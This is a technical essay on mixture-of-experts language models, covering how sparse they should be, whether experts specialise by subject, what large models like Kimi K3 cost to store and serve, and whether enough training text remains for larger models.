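Sarkar and colleagues found that they needed more than this for stable training, so they added some randomness to the selection. Experts just below the cut then sometimes get a token and a chance to improve. For K3, Moonshot AI replaced the gradual adjustment with a method called Quantile Balancing, which sets each expert's share from the distribution of the router's scores. It also developed a way to keep the load on the chips equal even when some experts are used more than others.

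A Chinese survey, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), describes the usual 2026 design as a combination of small experts, top-K selection and one of these balancing methods. According to the survey, more radical designs, including some with a million tiny experts, are still not used in industry because they spend too much time fetching parameters and doing many small multiplications.

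### How sparse a model should be

*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes conflicting early measurements of whether MoE designs would help the largest models. Clark and colleagues found in 2022 that MoE models generally beat dense ones, but by less as the models grew. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues replied in 2024 that the advantage shrank partly because of the experiment's design, which gave every model the same number of training tokens and kept the experts at one size. When they varied both, MoE models outperformed dense ones at every compute budget.

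Abnar and colleagues at Apple then measured how sparse a model should be. They trained models with five compute budgets, from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP, and left between 0 and 98 per cent of the experts unused for each token. At every budget, sparser models reached a lower loss, as long as their total size could grow. The best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense ones but fewer active parameters, so they needed less arithmetic per token and could train on more text within the same budget.

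Kimi Team ran a similar test before building K2. They kept eight active experts and one shared expert and varied the total, which held the arithmetic per token constant. To reach a loss of 1.5, a model that used one expert in 48 needed 1.69 times less compute than one that used one in 8, 1.39 times less than one in 16, and 1.15 times less than one in 32. These ratios imply that each doubling of the total number of experts cut the compute needed by about 17 per cent, and the saving did not appear to shrink over this range. That is still a modest gain for roughly twice the storage. The team also tested one in 64, but chose one in 48 because sparser models complicate the hardware set-up.

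Sarkar and colleagues at Amazon accounted for that complication, which neither experiment had done. They trained about 150 models with up to 79 billion total parameters, fitted a formula for the loss, and combined it with measurements of how fast real chips run each design. When they considered only compute, they found, as Abnar and colleagues did, that the sparsest models in the tested range were always best. But on 512 chips, the sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per useful operation as the densest, because it spent more time moving tokens between chips and multiplying small matrices.

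When the budget was a fixed number of chips for a fixed number of days, the predicted best model left between 91.5 and 96.3 per cent of its parameters unused. For 256 of Nvidia's B200 chips over 20 days, it had 14.5 billion active parameters out of about 330 billion. It would do 36 per cent less arithmetic in that time than a denser design, but reach a lower loss. DeepSeek-V3, A.X K2 and K3 fall within the predicted range, and K2, at 96.9 per cent, is just above it. The developers of these models can't have used the formula, which dates from August 2026, so the agreement is some evidence that the trade-off is real.

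The prediction for the 20-day run extrapolates to about 150 times the compute of the largest run the formula is based on. Sarkar and colleagues checked their method by training four models with up to 250 billion total parameters. The method correctly ranked the models by how efficiently the chips would run them, but it overstated the differences. The two sparsest ran at 84 and 69 per cent of the speed of the fastest, compared with the predicted 60 and 50 per cent. This suggests that the penalty for sparsity is smaller than the method assumes, in which case the best model would be somewhat sparser than predicted.

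Splitting the experts more finely involves the same trade-off. At a fixed total size, using more and smaller experts lowered the loss until each was a quarter as wide as an ordinary feed-forward block. At an eighth, the measured improvement flattened out or slightly reversed. The chips also did useful arithmetic at only about 8 per cent of their peak speed with the smallest experts, compared with 13 to 20 per cent with experts half as wide as an ordinary block.

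### What happens when total size is capped

All these results apply when the model's total size can grow. If memory or another constraint fixes that size, the best sparsity depends on how much compute the developer has.

Abnar and colleagues found that, for a fixed total size and compute budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate sparsity. Larger models did best with a smaller share of their experts in use, while below about 500 million parameters a fully dense model was best at most budgets. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), which reports 446 experiments at the Chinese company Tencent, also finds that the best active share shrinks as total size grows.

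More compute has the opposite effect. With the total size held fixed, it lowers the best sparsity, so each token should use more of the model. (The paper's closing summary states the reverse, but its detailed analysis supports this direction, and Sarkar and colleagues read it the same way.) A developer with little compute has to use less of the model on each token to get through enough text, and a larger compute budget loosens that constraint.

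*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) concludes that an MoE model can make better use of limited memory than a dense one. Engineers had generally assumed that MoE models waste memory, since most of their parameters are idle at any moment. The conclusion is based on more than 280 training runs, with models of up to 5 billion total parameters. An MoE model can use memory better because it does less arithmetic per token than a dense model of the same total size, so the same compute can train it on more text.

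This is the most useful result on sparsity for the argument about specialists. Suppose that total size stops at 2.8 trillion parameters while compute keeps getting cheaper. K3 uses less than 4 per cent of its parameters for each token, so its developer could use more compute without splitting the model, by raising that share many times over before the model became dense. It is uncertain how much this would improve the model, because the largest compute budget in the Apple experiments was about a three-thousandth of what Moonshot AI used to train K2.

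Using more of the model may matter most for reasoning. Abnar and colleagues compared sparse and dense models that had reached the same loss. Sparsity made no difference on tests of world knowledge and language understanding, but the denser models did better on reading comprehension, where a model answers questions about a passage. The researchers suspected that the sparse models did too little arithmetic per token. They cite 2024 work by Jelassi and colleagues, in which adding experts improved memorisation much more than reasoning.

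A model can make up for some of this by writing out more steps before it answers. Abnar and colleagues tested one MoE model and several dense ones on school mathematics problems, varying the length of their worked answers. Accuracy rose roughly in line with length for all of them, and the MoE model gained more per added word than its number of active parameters would suggest. This is weak evidence because it comes from only one MoE model, but it fits the explanation that sparse models lack computation more than knowledge.

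### More text for each active parameter

The best sparse models have fewer active parameters than the best dense ones and train on more text, so the rule of 20 tokens per parameter doesn't apply to them. One reading of the charts in Abnar and colleagues' paper is that a model that uses one expert in 8 should train on about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and a model that uses one in 32 should train on about six times as many.

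The paper doesn't state these multiples, and the formula that the team fitted to its results gives lower ones. It predicts the loss from total parameters N, training tokens D and the share of experts left unused, S:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ N^γ) + e

The other letters are constants fitted to the training runs. To find the best ratio, one holds compute, about 6 × (1 − S) × N × D, fixed and finds the N with the lowest loss. The published constants give the following results.

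| Training compute | One expert in 8 | One expert in 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.4 times the dense ratio | 3.3 times the dense ratio |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.8 times the dense ratio | 2.1 times the dense ratio |

The multiples shrink as compute grows, and far beyond the tested budgets the formula implies almost no difference between sparse and dense models. It probably isn't reliable at that range. It explains 99 per cent of the variation in the runs used to fit it, but only 68 per cent in the sparsest runs, which the team had set aside as a check. The calculation also treats the share of experts in use as the share of parameters in use. The evidence supports only the claim that sparse models do best with more tokens per active parameter than dense models, probably two to six times as many at the budgets tested.

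Larger training runs don't establish the best ratio of training tokens to active parameters. Sarkar and colleagues predicted an optimum of 98 for their 20-day run, nearly five times the Chinchilla ratio, but none of the runs behind the prediction went above 70. Kimi K2's ratio is much higher, at about 475, partly because longer training is more worthwhile for a model that will be heavily used. Either way, sparsity reduces the compute needed for training, but not the text, which would become a problem if text ran short.

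### Whether experts are subject specialists

Nobody assigns subjects to the experts in an MoE model. They start with random parameters, and the router and the experts learn together from the same text, with the single goal of predicting the next token. If one expert handled medicine and another handled law, the model would already be a team of specialists, and its success would support Claim 3.

Mixtral, which the French company Mistral AI released in December 2023, has eight experts in each layer and uses two per token. When Mistral checked whether the experts specialized by subject, it found that papers on biology, philosophy and physical science went to them in almost the same proportions. Only a set of mathematics problems was distributed slightly differently. The patterns it found had more to do with form, such as indentation in computer code, which tended to go to the same experts.

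Experts specialise more clearly in models that have more, smaller experts. In an open model released in 2024 with 64 experts per layer, some experts handled far more than an even share of scientific papers or program code, while ordinary web text was spread more evenly across the experts.

More recent work has tested whether such differences are useful. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) describes ExpertLens, a method that scores experts by how closely their associated words relate to a subject. In Kimi-VL, a smaller Moonshot AI model that handles images as well as text, the researchers picked 560 experts for mathematics, 301 for medicine and 349 for satellite and aerial imagery. They trained the model on the three subjects in turn, adjusting only the experts picked for each. For comparison, they also trained it by adjusting the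 same number of randomly chosen experts, and by adjusting the whole model.

| What the training adjusted | Mathematics | Medicine | Aerial imagery | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen experts | 40.2 | 46.5 | 48.4 | 45.0 |
| Experts picked for the subject | 41.5 | 51.4 | 51.0 | 48.0 |
| The whole model | 40.0 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 47.4 |

The experts picked for medicine beat random ones by almost five points, so the link between experts and subjects matters for performance. In mathematics the gap was only 1.3 points, perhaps because mathematical reasoning is spread more widely through the model, though a difference that small could also be noise. A subject can have hundreds of experts, so they don't correspond one-to-one with professions. The medical experts also depend on attention and the other layers for their input, so they couldn't work on their own as a medical model.

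Load balancing also limits specialisation by subject. If the software has to spread work evenly across the experts within every passage, a page of medical text must use all of them, including any that would be better at law. Balancing over a large batch of mixed text lets medical pages go mostly to some experts and pages of code mostly to others. Developers therefore have some control over how much experts specialise by subject.

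### What this changes in the case for specialists

A set of 27 dense specialist models with 104 billion parameters each would take up about as much storage as K3, and each model would need about as much arithmetic per token. If the developer trained the whole set with K3's compute, each model would train on average on one twenty-seventh as many tokens as K3 did. Each expert in K3 processes even fewer, one token in 56 on average, because only 16 of the 896 experts are used for each token. But the 55 billion or so parameters that every token uses learn from all the text, and the router can combine experts in ways that a split by subject would prevent. For example, the answer to a question about a drug dose can draw on what the model has learned from arithmetic.

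Claim 3 depends on crowding doing more harm than the loss of shared skills. An MoE model eases crowding because a developer can add capacity for each subject with little extra arithmetic, and it avoids losing shared skills because the subjects still share a model. It partly resembles the human division of labour, in that most parts of the model process only a small share of the text. But joint training produces this division, in whatever way reduces the training loss. Developers can also train models separately and then join them into an MoE, but the scaling evidence here comes from models trained as one.

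This design helps with a limit on arithmetic, the kind Patel had in mind, much more than with a limit on storage. Any of K3's experts may be needed for the next token, so the whole model has to be stored where the chips can reach it quickly, including the 96 per cent that the current token doesn't use.

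## Storing and serving a large model, and the size that pays

After training, a developer has to keep the whole model in fast memory for as long as people use it. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. The files that Moonshot AI released are a little larger, at 1.56 terabytes, because the settings published with the model keep attention, the shared experts and a few other parts at higher precision.

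Each accelerator in Nvidia's GB300 rack has 288 gigabytes of HBM, twice as much as the older H200, according to the vLLM project (2026), which makes a widely used program for running language models. The rack links 72 of these accelerators closely enough to work on one model, for a total of 20.7 terabytes.

| Total parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Accelerators needed | Share of one rack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
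| 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 5 | 7% |
| 10 trillion | 5 TB | 18 | 24% |
| 41 trillion | 20.5 TB | 72 | 99% |
| 100 trillion | 50 TB | 174 | 2.4 racks |

These counts assume memory holds only weights. The chips also need memory for the key-value cache, which stores attention's intermediate results for every conversation in progress. If the cache takes a third of the rack's memory, the rack can hold a model of about 28 trillion parameters, ten times the size of K3.

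One rack is a convenient limit on model size, but a larger model could spread over several. The cloud company CoreWeave keeps each copy of K3 inside one rack because the links between racks are slower. Even the sparse model of roughly 120 trillion parameters at the soft training limit would fit in three racks.

### Reading the weights for every token

A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip has to read the parameters from HBM, do one multiplication and one addition with each, and start again. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for a dense model on one accelerator. Suppose the model has N parameters of p bytes each, the memory delivers W bytes per second, the chip does F operations per second, and the software serves b requests at once. Then

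time per token = the larger of pN/W (reading) and 2Nb/F (arithmetic)

To generate each token for a single user, an H100 running a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits takes 21 milliseconds to read the weights and 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. The user therefore gets at most 48 tokens per second, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

A second request adds arithmetic but no reading, because the chip can use each parameter for both requests once it has fetched it. Reading and arithmetic take equally long when

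b = pF/2W ≈ 299

This is the same 299 as in the training calculation, since both come from the chip's ratio of arithmetic speed to memory speed. With 299 requests at once, each user still gets 48 tokens per second, and the chip produces more than 14,000 per second in total. At Erdil's rental price of $2 an hour, the cost falls from about $12 per million tokens to 4 cents. Real systems don't reach these figures, partly because the weights leave only about 10 gigabytes of an H100's memory for 299 conversations.

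Splitting each layer over more chips shortens the time spent reading weights, but the chips then spend longer exchanging results, so beyond some number, adding chips makes the model slower. The same 70-billion-parameter model, with 80 layers, runs fastest on 16 H100s, at about 310 tokens per second, according to Erdil's simplified formula. If the number of layers stays the same, the shortest possible time per token grows with roughly the cube root of the model's size, so a model eight times as large would generate tokens a little under half as fast. Reading weights makes large models slower and more expensive, but it doesn't set a maximum size.

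For a single request to an MoE model, the chips have to read only the active parameters, 104 billion in K3. But different tokens use different experts. If tokens are routed evenly and independently, one token uses 1.8 per cent of the experts in a layer, 54 tokens together use about 62 per cent, and 256 use 99 per cent. With a few hundred requests at once, the chips have to read almost the whole model at every step.

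Reading time then depends on total parameters, while arithmetic depends on active ones. The number of requests at which they balance becomes

b = (pF/2W) × (total parameters / active parameters)

The last ratio is 27 for K3. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit arithmetic on H100s, the balance comes at about 4,000 simultaneous requests, compared with 150 for a dense model. A very sparse model is therefore cheap to run only for a provider with a lot of traffic.

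A user's report on Moonshot AI's download page for K3 shows how much sharing helps. On 16 H200s, the model generated 16.8 tokens per second for one request and 147 in total for 54 requests. The median wait for a 512-token answer only about doubled, from 28 to 60 seconds. The user attributes the slow single-request speed to unpacking 4-bit numbers, which the H200 can't calculate with directly, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of memory reads.

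### How many accelerators K3 needs

In its announcement of Kimi K3, Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators because serving is more efficient on a larger group of chips with fast links. The model can run on far fewer. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) supplies a command for running it on eight Nvidia B300s or eight AMD MI355Xs. CoreWeave uses at least eight accelerators per copy of the model and fits up to nine copies in a GB300 rack.

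Kimi K3's weights need slightly more memory than eight accelerators of the previous generation have. According to *Kimi K3 from day zero*, the small provider Umans AI's account of running the model, eight B200s have 1,536 gigabytes of HBM, while eight of the newer B300s have 2,304. Google Cloud uses 16 of the older accelerators.

The smallest workable set-up has little memory left for users' text. In the test on 16 H200s, the software had room for about 309,000 tokens across all users after loading the weights. That is less than a third of the longest text K3 accepts from a single user, though the test used cautious settings.

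With more accelerators, each holds fewer experts and can serve more users with every read. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* compares a linked rack with a single machine of eight B200s, both running an earlier Moonshot model. The rack reached 12,587 tokens per second per accelerator, 3.1 times the single machine's 4,021. However, the best result came with the experts spread over only eight of the rack's accelerators during writing, so the test is better evidence for fast links than for spreading experts over 64 accelerators.

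For K3, SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports 6,083 tokens per second per accelerator when each user gets 50 tokens per second, at a cost of $0.10 per million tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* gives 4,579 tokens and $0.11 for the rack of older chips. Both costs are for a coding workload and count tokens read as well as tokens written, so they aren't comparable with Moonshot AI's price of $15 per million tokens written.

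The B300 figures imply a price of about $2.20 per accelerator per hour. At that rate, the eight accelerators for one copy of K3 would cost around $150,000 a year, and three racks for a model with 100 trillion parameters about $4 million. A large AI company could easily afford that, but it would have more trouble finding enough simultaneous requests to keep the racks busy.

### Fitting a model into less fast memory

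At 16 bits per parameter, K3 would take 5.6 terabytes, four times as much as at 4 bits. Moonshot AI trained the model with low-precision weights from the fine-tuning stage onwards so that it could adapt to the rounding. Lowering precision further can't provide many more savings like this. Going from 4 bits to 1 would cut storage by at most another factor of four, and a one-bit parameter can have only two values.

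Servers also have ordinary memory (DRAM), which is cheaper than HBM, but a typical link from it to the GPU carries only about 64 gigabytes per second, a fiftieth of the speed of an H100's HBM. Eight such links could fetch the experts for one K3 token in about 0.05 seconds, which a single user might tolerate. With hundreds of users, the links would have to fetch nearly all the experts at every step, which would take almost three seconds. The software can't start fetching early, because the router picks a layer's experts only when the token reaches that layer.

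Engram, a design from DeepSeek and Peking University, avoids this problem by making the location of some parameters depend only on the text. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, which adds a large table with entries for sequences of two or three tokens, such as parts of a name or a stock phrase. A fixed calculation (a hash) turns each sequence into a position in the table. The model multiplies the entry by a number between 0 and 1, which can suppress an entry that doesn't fit the context, and adds the result to its own numbers for the token. Because the sequence is available before the model processes it, the software can fetch the entry while the chip works on earlier layers.

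Cheng and colleagues stored a 100-billion-parameter table in a server's ordinary memory and measured how much this slowed two dense models. The 4-billion-parameter model generated 1.9 per cent fewer tokens per second, and the 8-billion-parameter model generated 2.8 per cent fewer. The test measured only speed, and neither model was an MoE.

To measure quality, the researchers trained three models, each with 3.8 billion active parameters, on 262 billion tokens. The first was an MoE model with 26.7 billion parameters. The second had the same total size, but a table of 5.7 billion parameters replaced 17 of the 72 routed experts in each layer. The third had a table of 18.5 billion parameters, for 39.5 billion in total.

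| Test | MoE only | Table, same total size | Larger table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

Surprisingly, a table of short phrases improved reasoning more than it improved recall of facts. The researchers argue that an ordinary model uses its first few layers to piece together names and set phrases, and that the table frees those layers for other work. As evidence, they found that the fifth layer of the model with the table was most similar to roughly the twelfth layer of the plain MoE.

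The table also seems to hold most of the facts. When the researchers switched it off, the model kept only 29 per cent of its TriviaQA score but 93 per cent of its score on a reading comprehension test. They caution that the model had never trained without the table, which could exaggerate the drop in scores.

A table can replace only some of the experts. With total size fixed, loss was lowest when the table held 20 to 25 per cent of the inactive parameters, and the model got worse when it held much more. If the same share were right for K3, about 0.35 terabytes could move out of HBM, leaving 1.2 terabytes there. Adding a table to a complete model is more promising, because loss kept falling as the table grew to about 13 billion parameters. But the largest model in these experiments was one-seventieth the size of K3.

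Retrieval goes further by keeping facts outside the model. A program searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages. In 2022, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reported that a model with a twenty-fifth of GPT-3's parameters predicted text about as well as GPT-3 when it had access to a database of 2 trillion tokens. Looking things up helps the largest models too. According to the Kimi model card, K3's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, rose from 43.5 per cent to 56.0 per cent when it could use tools.

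Smaller models need retrieval more, but it may not be enough. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open model with 375 billion parameters, less than a seventh as many as K3. The model came first or second among open models on most tests of coding and of multi-step work with tools, but it did less well on a test of factual recall and on the hardest scientific problems. Retrieval can supply a missing fact, but it helps much less when a model can't follow a physics argument.

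### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory makers couldn't keep up with demand from AI companies in 2026. SK Hynix, the largest maker of HBM, said in October 2025 that customers had already reserved its whole output for 2026, and Micron reported the same for its HBM in December. HBM takes about three times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so factories that switched to it made less of other memory. In February 2026, the market research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would nearly double in one quarter.

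The shortage therefore also makes the obvious substitute more expensive, because an Engram table in a server's main memory uses DRAM. Cheng and colleagues suggest storing rarely used entries on solid-state drives, which would work because a small share of phrases accounts for most lookups. These drives use a different kind of memory chip, but that was also in short supply.

Moonshot AI had to stop taking new subscribers after K3's launch because it was short of computing capacity, according to genaiassembling, in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Such a shortage temporarily limits how many copies of a model can run. The limit is tighter for larger models, but nine separate specialists take up as much capacity as nine copies of one general model of the same size.

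### Training cost against serving cost

The 20-token rule leaves out the cost of serving. For a dense model that processes T tokens over its lifetime,

lifetime compute ≈ 6ND + 2NT

A smaller model reduces the second term, but it needs more training text to reach the same loss, which adds to the first term. Finding the best size requires a formula for how loss depends on N and D.

Hoffmann and colleagues published one with their Chinchilla results, but it was wrong in a way that matters here. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original software had stopped before reaching the best fit, and that rounding had made the published numbers worse. Their corrected version is

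L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, is the natural starting point. Halving N to 35 billion raises the middle term from 0.0815 to 0.1037. To keep the loss the same, the last term has to fall from 0.0752 to 0.0530, which takes 3.65 trillion tokens. Training compute rises from 5.9 × 10²³ to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, a difference of 1.8 × 10²³. The smaller model then saves 2 × 35 billion operations on every token it processes, so it makes up the difference after

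1.78 × 10²³ / (7 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2.5 trillion tokens

The fit as originally published gives a misleading answer. It implies that the smaller, 35-billion-parameter model needs only 2.36 trillion tokens of text, which would make it 16 per cent cheaper to train as well as cheaper to run, with no extra training cost to recover. That contradicts the finding that Chinchilla was close to the best size for its compute. The answers differ because the faulty fit implies that training is cheapest at about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected fit implies about 20, in line with the other two methods in the original paper. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also finds that the 20-token guidance holds up.

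Google said in October 2025 that its products were processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. At that rate, 2.5 trillion tokens take about an hour and a half, although Google's total covers many models. The first halving is clearly worthwhile for any widely used model. The second requires much more compute, as the corrected fit shows for three models with the same loss.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Lifetime compute, 1 trillion tokens served | 10 trillion served | 100 trillion served |
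| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 7.3 × 10²³ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |

Halving the model's size a second time needs nearly twice as much text as Kimi K2's whole training run, and it saves compute overall only after the model has served another 66 trillion tokens. According to the formula, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not reach Chinchilla's loss with any amount of text. Heavy use therefore favors a smaller model only down to a limit, and wanting a better model raises the best size.

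Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, made a similar calculation and concluded that a developer expecting about a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer than the Chinchilla rule suggests. They also trained 47 models, some on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the models were still improving at that point. But formulas fitted only to ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overstated the benefit of the extra text. The smallest model in the table, at 1,700 tokens per parameter, is well outside that range, so it would probably need more than the 29 trillion tokens shown.

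The calculation also treats an operation as costing no more in serving than in training, although serving usually wastes more of the chip's time. If each serving operation cost three times as much, the first halving would pay for itself after about 850 billion tokens. In an MoE model, compute depends on active parameters, so heavy use mainly gives a developer a reason to reduce those. Total parameters mainly affect memory, which is why the largest recent models are so sparse.

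### Smaller flagship models, then larger ones

Developers seem to have followed this logic in 2023 and 2024. Unofficial reports put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 1.8 trillion total parameters. In December 2024, Erdil estimated from prices and speeds that its successor GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. Neither company has confirmed these numbers, and an estimate from speed could easily be off by a factor of two, but the newer models were almost certainly smaller than GPT-4, and they were also cheaper, faster and better.

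OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model yet, without giving its size, and charged outside developers $150 per million tokens generated. In April it announced that it would end developers' access to the model in July. It recommended GPT-4.1 as a replacement, which cost $8 per million tokens and, according to OpenAI, did as well or better on many tasks. This is good evidence that customers wouldn't pay almost twenty times as much for what GPT-4.5 added. It is weaker evidence against large models in general, because OpenAI was also short of chips and was getting large gains from training smaller models to reason at length.

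Distillation gives developers another reason to sell a smaller model than the largest they can train. The small model learns from the large one's answers, or from the probabilities that the large one assigns to each possible next token. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on worked solutions from its much larger R1. The smaller model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 47.0 per cent for the same starting model trained by trial and error without R1's help. A developer can therefore spend heavily on training one large model and recover the cost by selling cheap small ones. Distillation reduces the size of the model that has to be served, but someone still has to train the large one.

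By 2026 the flagship models with published sizes were growing again. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active, according to genaiassembling, compared with 671 billion and 37 billion for V3. K3 is larger on both counts. Its technical report, as genaiassembling summarises it, argues that open developers had spent two years improving what happens after initial training while their models stayed at around a trillion parameters. It argues that they would end up with similar results and fall further behind the closed models.

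Cheaper serving made this growth possible. The high-bandwidth memory on one accelerator doubled between the H200 and the B300, and two B300s can hold all the weights of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, according to vLLM. The rest of the savings came from sparsity and 4-bit weights. K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, a tenth of GPT-4.5's price.

Models use different numbers of tokens for the same job, so the price per token alone doesn't determine what the job costs. Genaiassembling reports that K3 did a web research test at half the cost of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Она точно лучше Grok 4.5 и может обойти Kimi*, Min Choi says tasks cost about three times as much on K3 as on Grok 4.5, although by his count K3 has less than twice as many parameters. Neither figure is firm, because the first comes from Moonshot AI's own report and the second from an outsider.

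### A range of sizes, with some exceptions

Developers have mostly responded to serving costs by offering general models in several sizes. Anthropic sells Claude as Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and Google sells Gemini as Pro and Flash. The companies don't publish the sizes, but the prices and speeds make their order almost certain. None of these models is named as a specialist in a subject. K3 also has settings for low, high and maximum effort, which change the cost of an answer without changing the model.

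Coding is the main exception. OpenAI had its Codex models, and Moonshot AI released Kimi-K2.7-Code before K3. Judging by its name, Kimi-K2.7-Code was probably a general K2 model trained further on code, not one trained on code from the start. These models also gave way to general ones. GPT-5.4 overtook Codex, according to the blog post that opened this discussion, and Moonshot AI presented K3 as its best model for coding and other work. The small models from Microsoft, Cloudflare and JetBrains are better counterexamples, because at least some of them were built to keep costs low. The pattern holds for flagship models but not for cheap, routine jobs, where a narrow model can be good enough.

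Moonshot AI even had the beginnings of a range of models specialized by subject. According to genaiassembling, the nine temporary versions that it merged into K3 covered general use, work with tools, and coding. The company hasn't said that it merged them to reduce serving costs, but that would have been a good reason. A provider with enough traffic for one copy of K3 would need nine times the memory to keep nine specialists of the same size ready, and each read of a specialist's weights would serve only a ninth as many requests.

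A provider with enough traffic for nine copies of K3 could replace them with nine specialists of the same size and use no extra memory. It would lose some flexibility, because an idle law model can't take over requests about code when demand shifts during the day. Even slightly smaller specialists could save this provider money if they were as good as K3 in their own subjects. A provider with traffic for just one copy would save memory only if each of the nine specialists were less than a ninth of the size of K3.

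## Whether there is enough data for larger models

A developer can buy more memory for a larger model, but not much more human writing to train it on. Enlarging a model without adding training text brings smaller and smaller gains. In the corrected Chinchilla formula from the previous section, making Chinchilla ten times as large cuts the loss caused by limited size from 0.0815 to 0.0366, but the loss caused by limited text stays at 0.0752. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same text would have a total loss of about 1.89. If the developer also used ten times as much text, the loss caused by limited text would fall to 0.0324, and the total improvement would nearly double.

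### The supply of text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised June 2024) gives a widely cited estimate of the supply. It starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Those central values give about 440 trillion tokens. The full calculation, which allows for uncertainty in each number, gives 510 trillion, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

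Much of that text is too poor to be useful. Based on filtering experiments, the researchers thought developers could use between 10 and 40 per cent of it, after removing duplicates, without much harm to the model. They also assumed that training on the same text several times could be worth as much as having up to five times the text. A summary of the revised work, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, puts the resulting total at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This total includes repetition. At the central estimate for the web, the distinct usable text comes to between 50 trillion and 200 trillion tokens.

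Training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, while the indexed web was growing by at most 10 per cent. Villalobos and colleagues therefore projected that the largest training runs would use the whole supply between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. If developers trained on five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, this would happen about a year earlier.

Published training sets are still far smaller than the supply of data. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) gives the two largest in the table, and the 2026 figures come from *Motif 3* (2026) and *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026).

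| Model | Year | Training set | Share of 300 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion tokens | 5% |
| Qwen 3 | 2025 | 36 trillion | 12% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 40 trillion | 13% |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion | 4% |
| LLM-jp-4 | 2026 | 10.5 trillion | 4% |

If the largest training sets had grown 2.4 times a year from the 10 trillion tokens typical in 2024, they would have reached about 58 trillion in 2026. None of these sets is that large, but this is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the leading closed developers mostly keep their training sets secret. The counts also depend on how text is divided into tokens. Motif 3's tokens can span several words, so its training set would come to more than 15 trillion if it were counted in other models' tokens.

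Small models can also use a lot of text for their size. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* has 0.9 billion parameters and trained on 5 trillion tokens, or about 5,700 tokens per parameter.

### Nesov's calculation for sparse models

MoE models do best with more text per active parameter than dense ones, so their developers could run short sooner. Nesov's post estimates how much text they would need. If a model has A active parameters and trains on r tokens for each of them, then D = rA, and

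C ≈ 6AD = 6D²/r, so D ≈ √(rC/6)

Nesov sets r at 240. For a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which he expected to be possible in 2026, this gives

D ≈ √(240 × 4 × 10²⁷ / 6) = 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens

That is 400 trillion tokens for a model with 1.7 trillion active parameters, sixteen times as many as Kimi K3 has. A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which he thought possible by 2028 or 2029, would need about 1,400 trillion tokens.

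| Tokens per active parameter | Text for 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Text for 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 (dense, Chinchilla rule) | 115 trillion | 410 trillion |
| 120 (one expert in 8) | 280 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| 240 (one expert in 32) | 400 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

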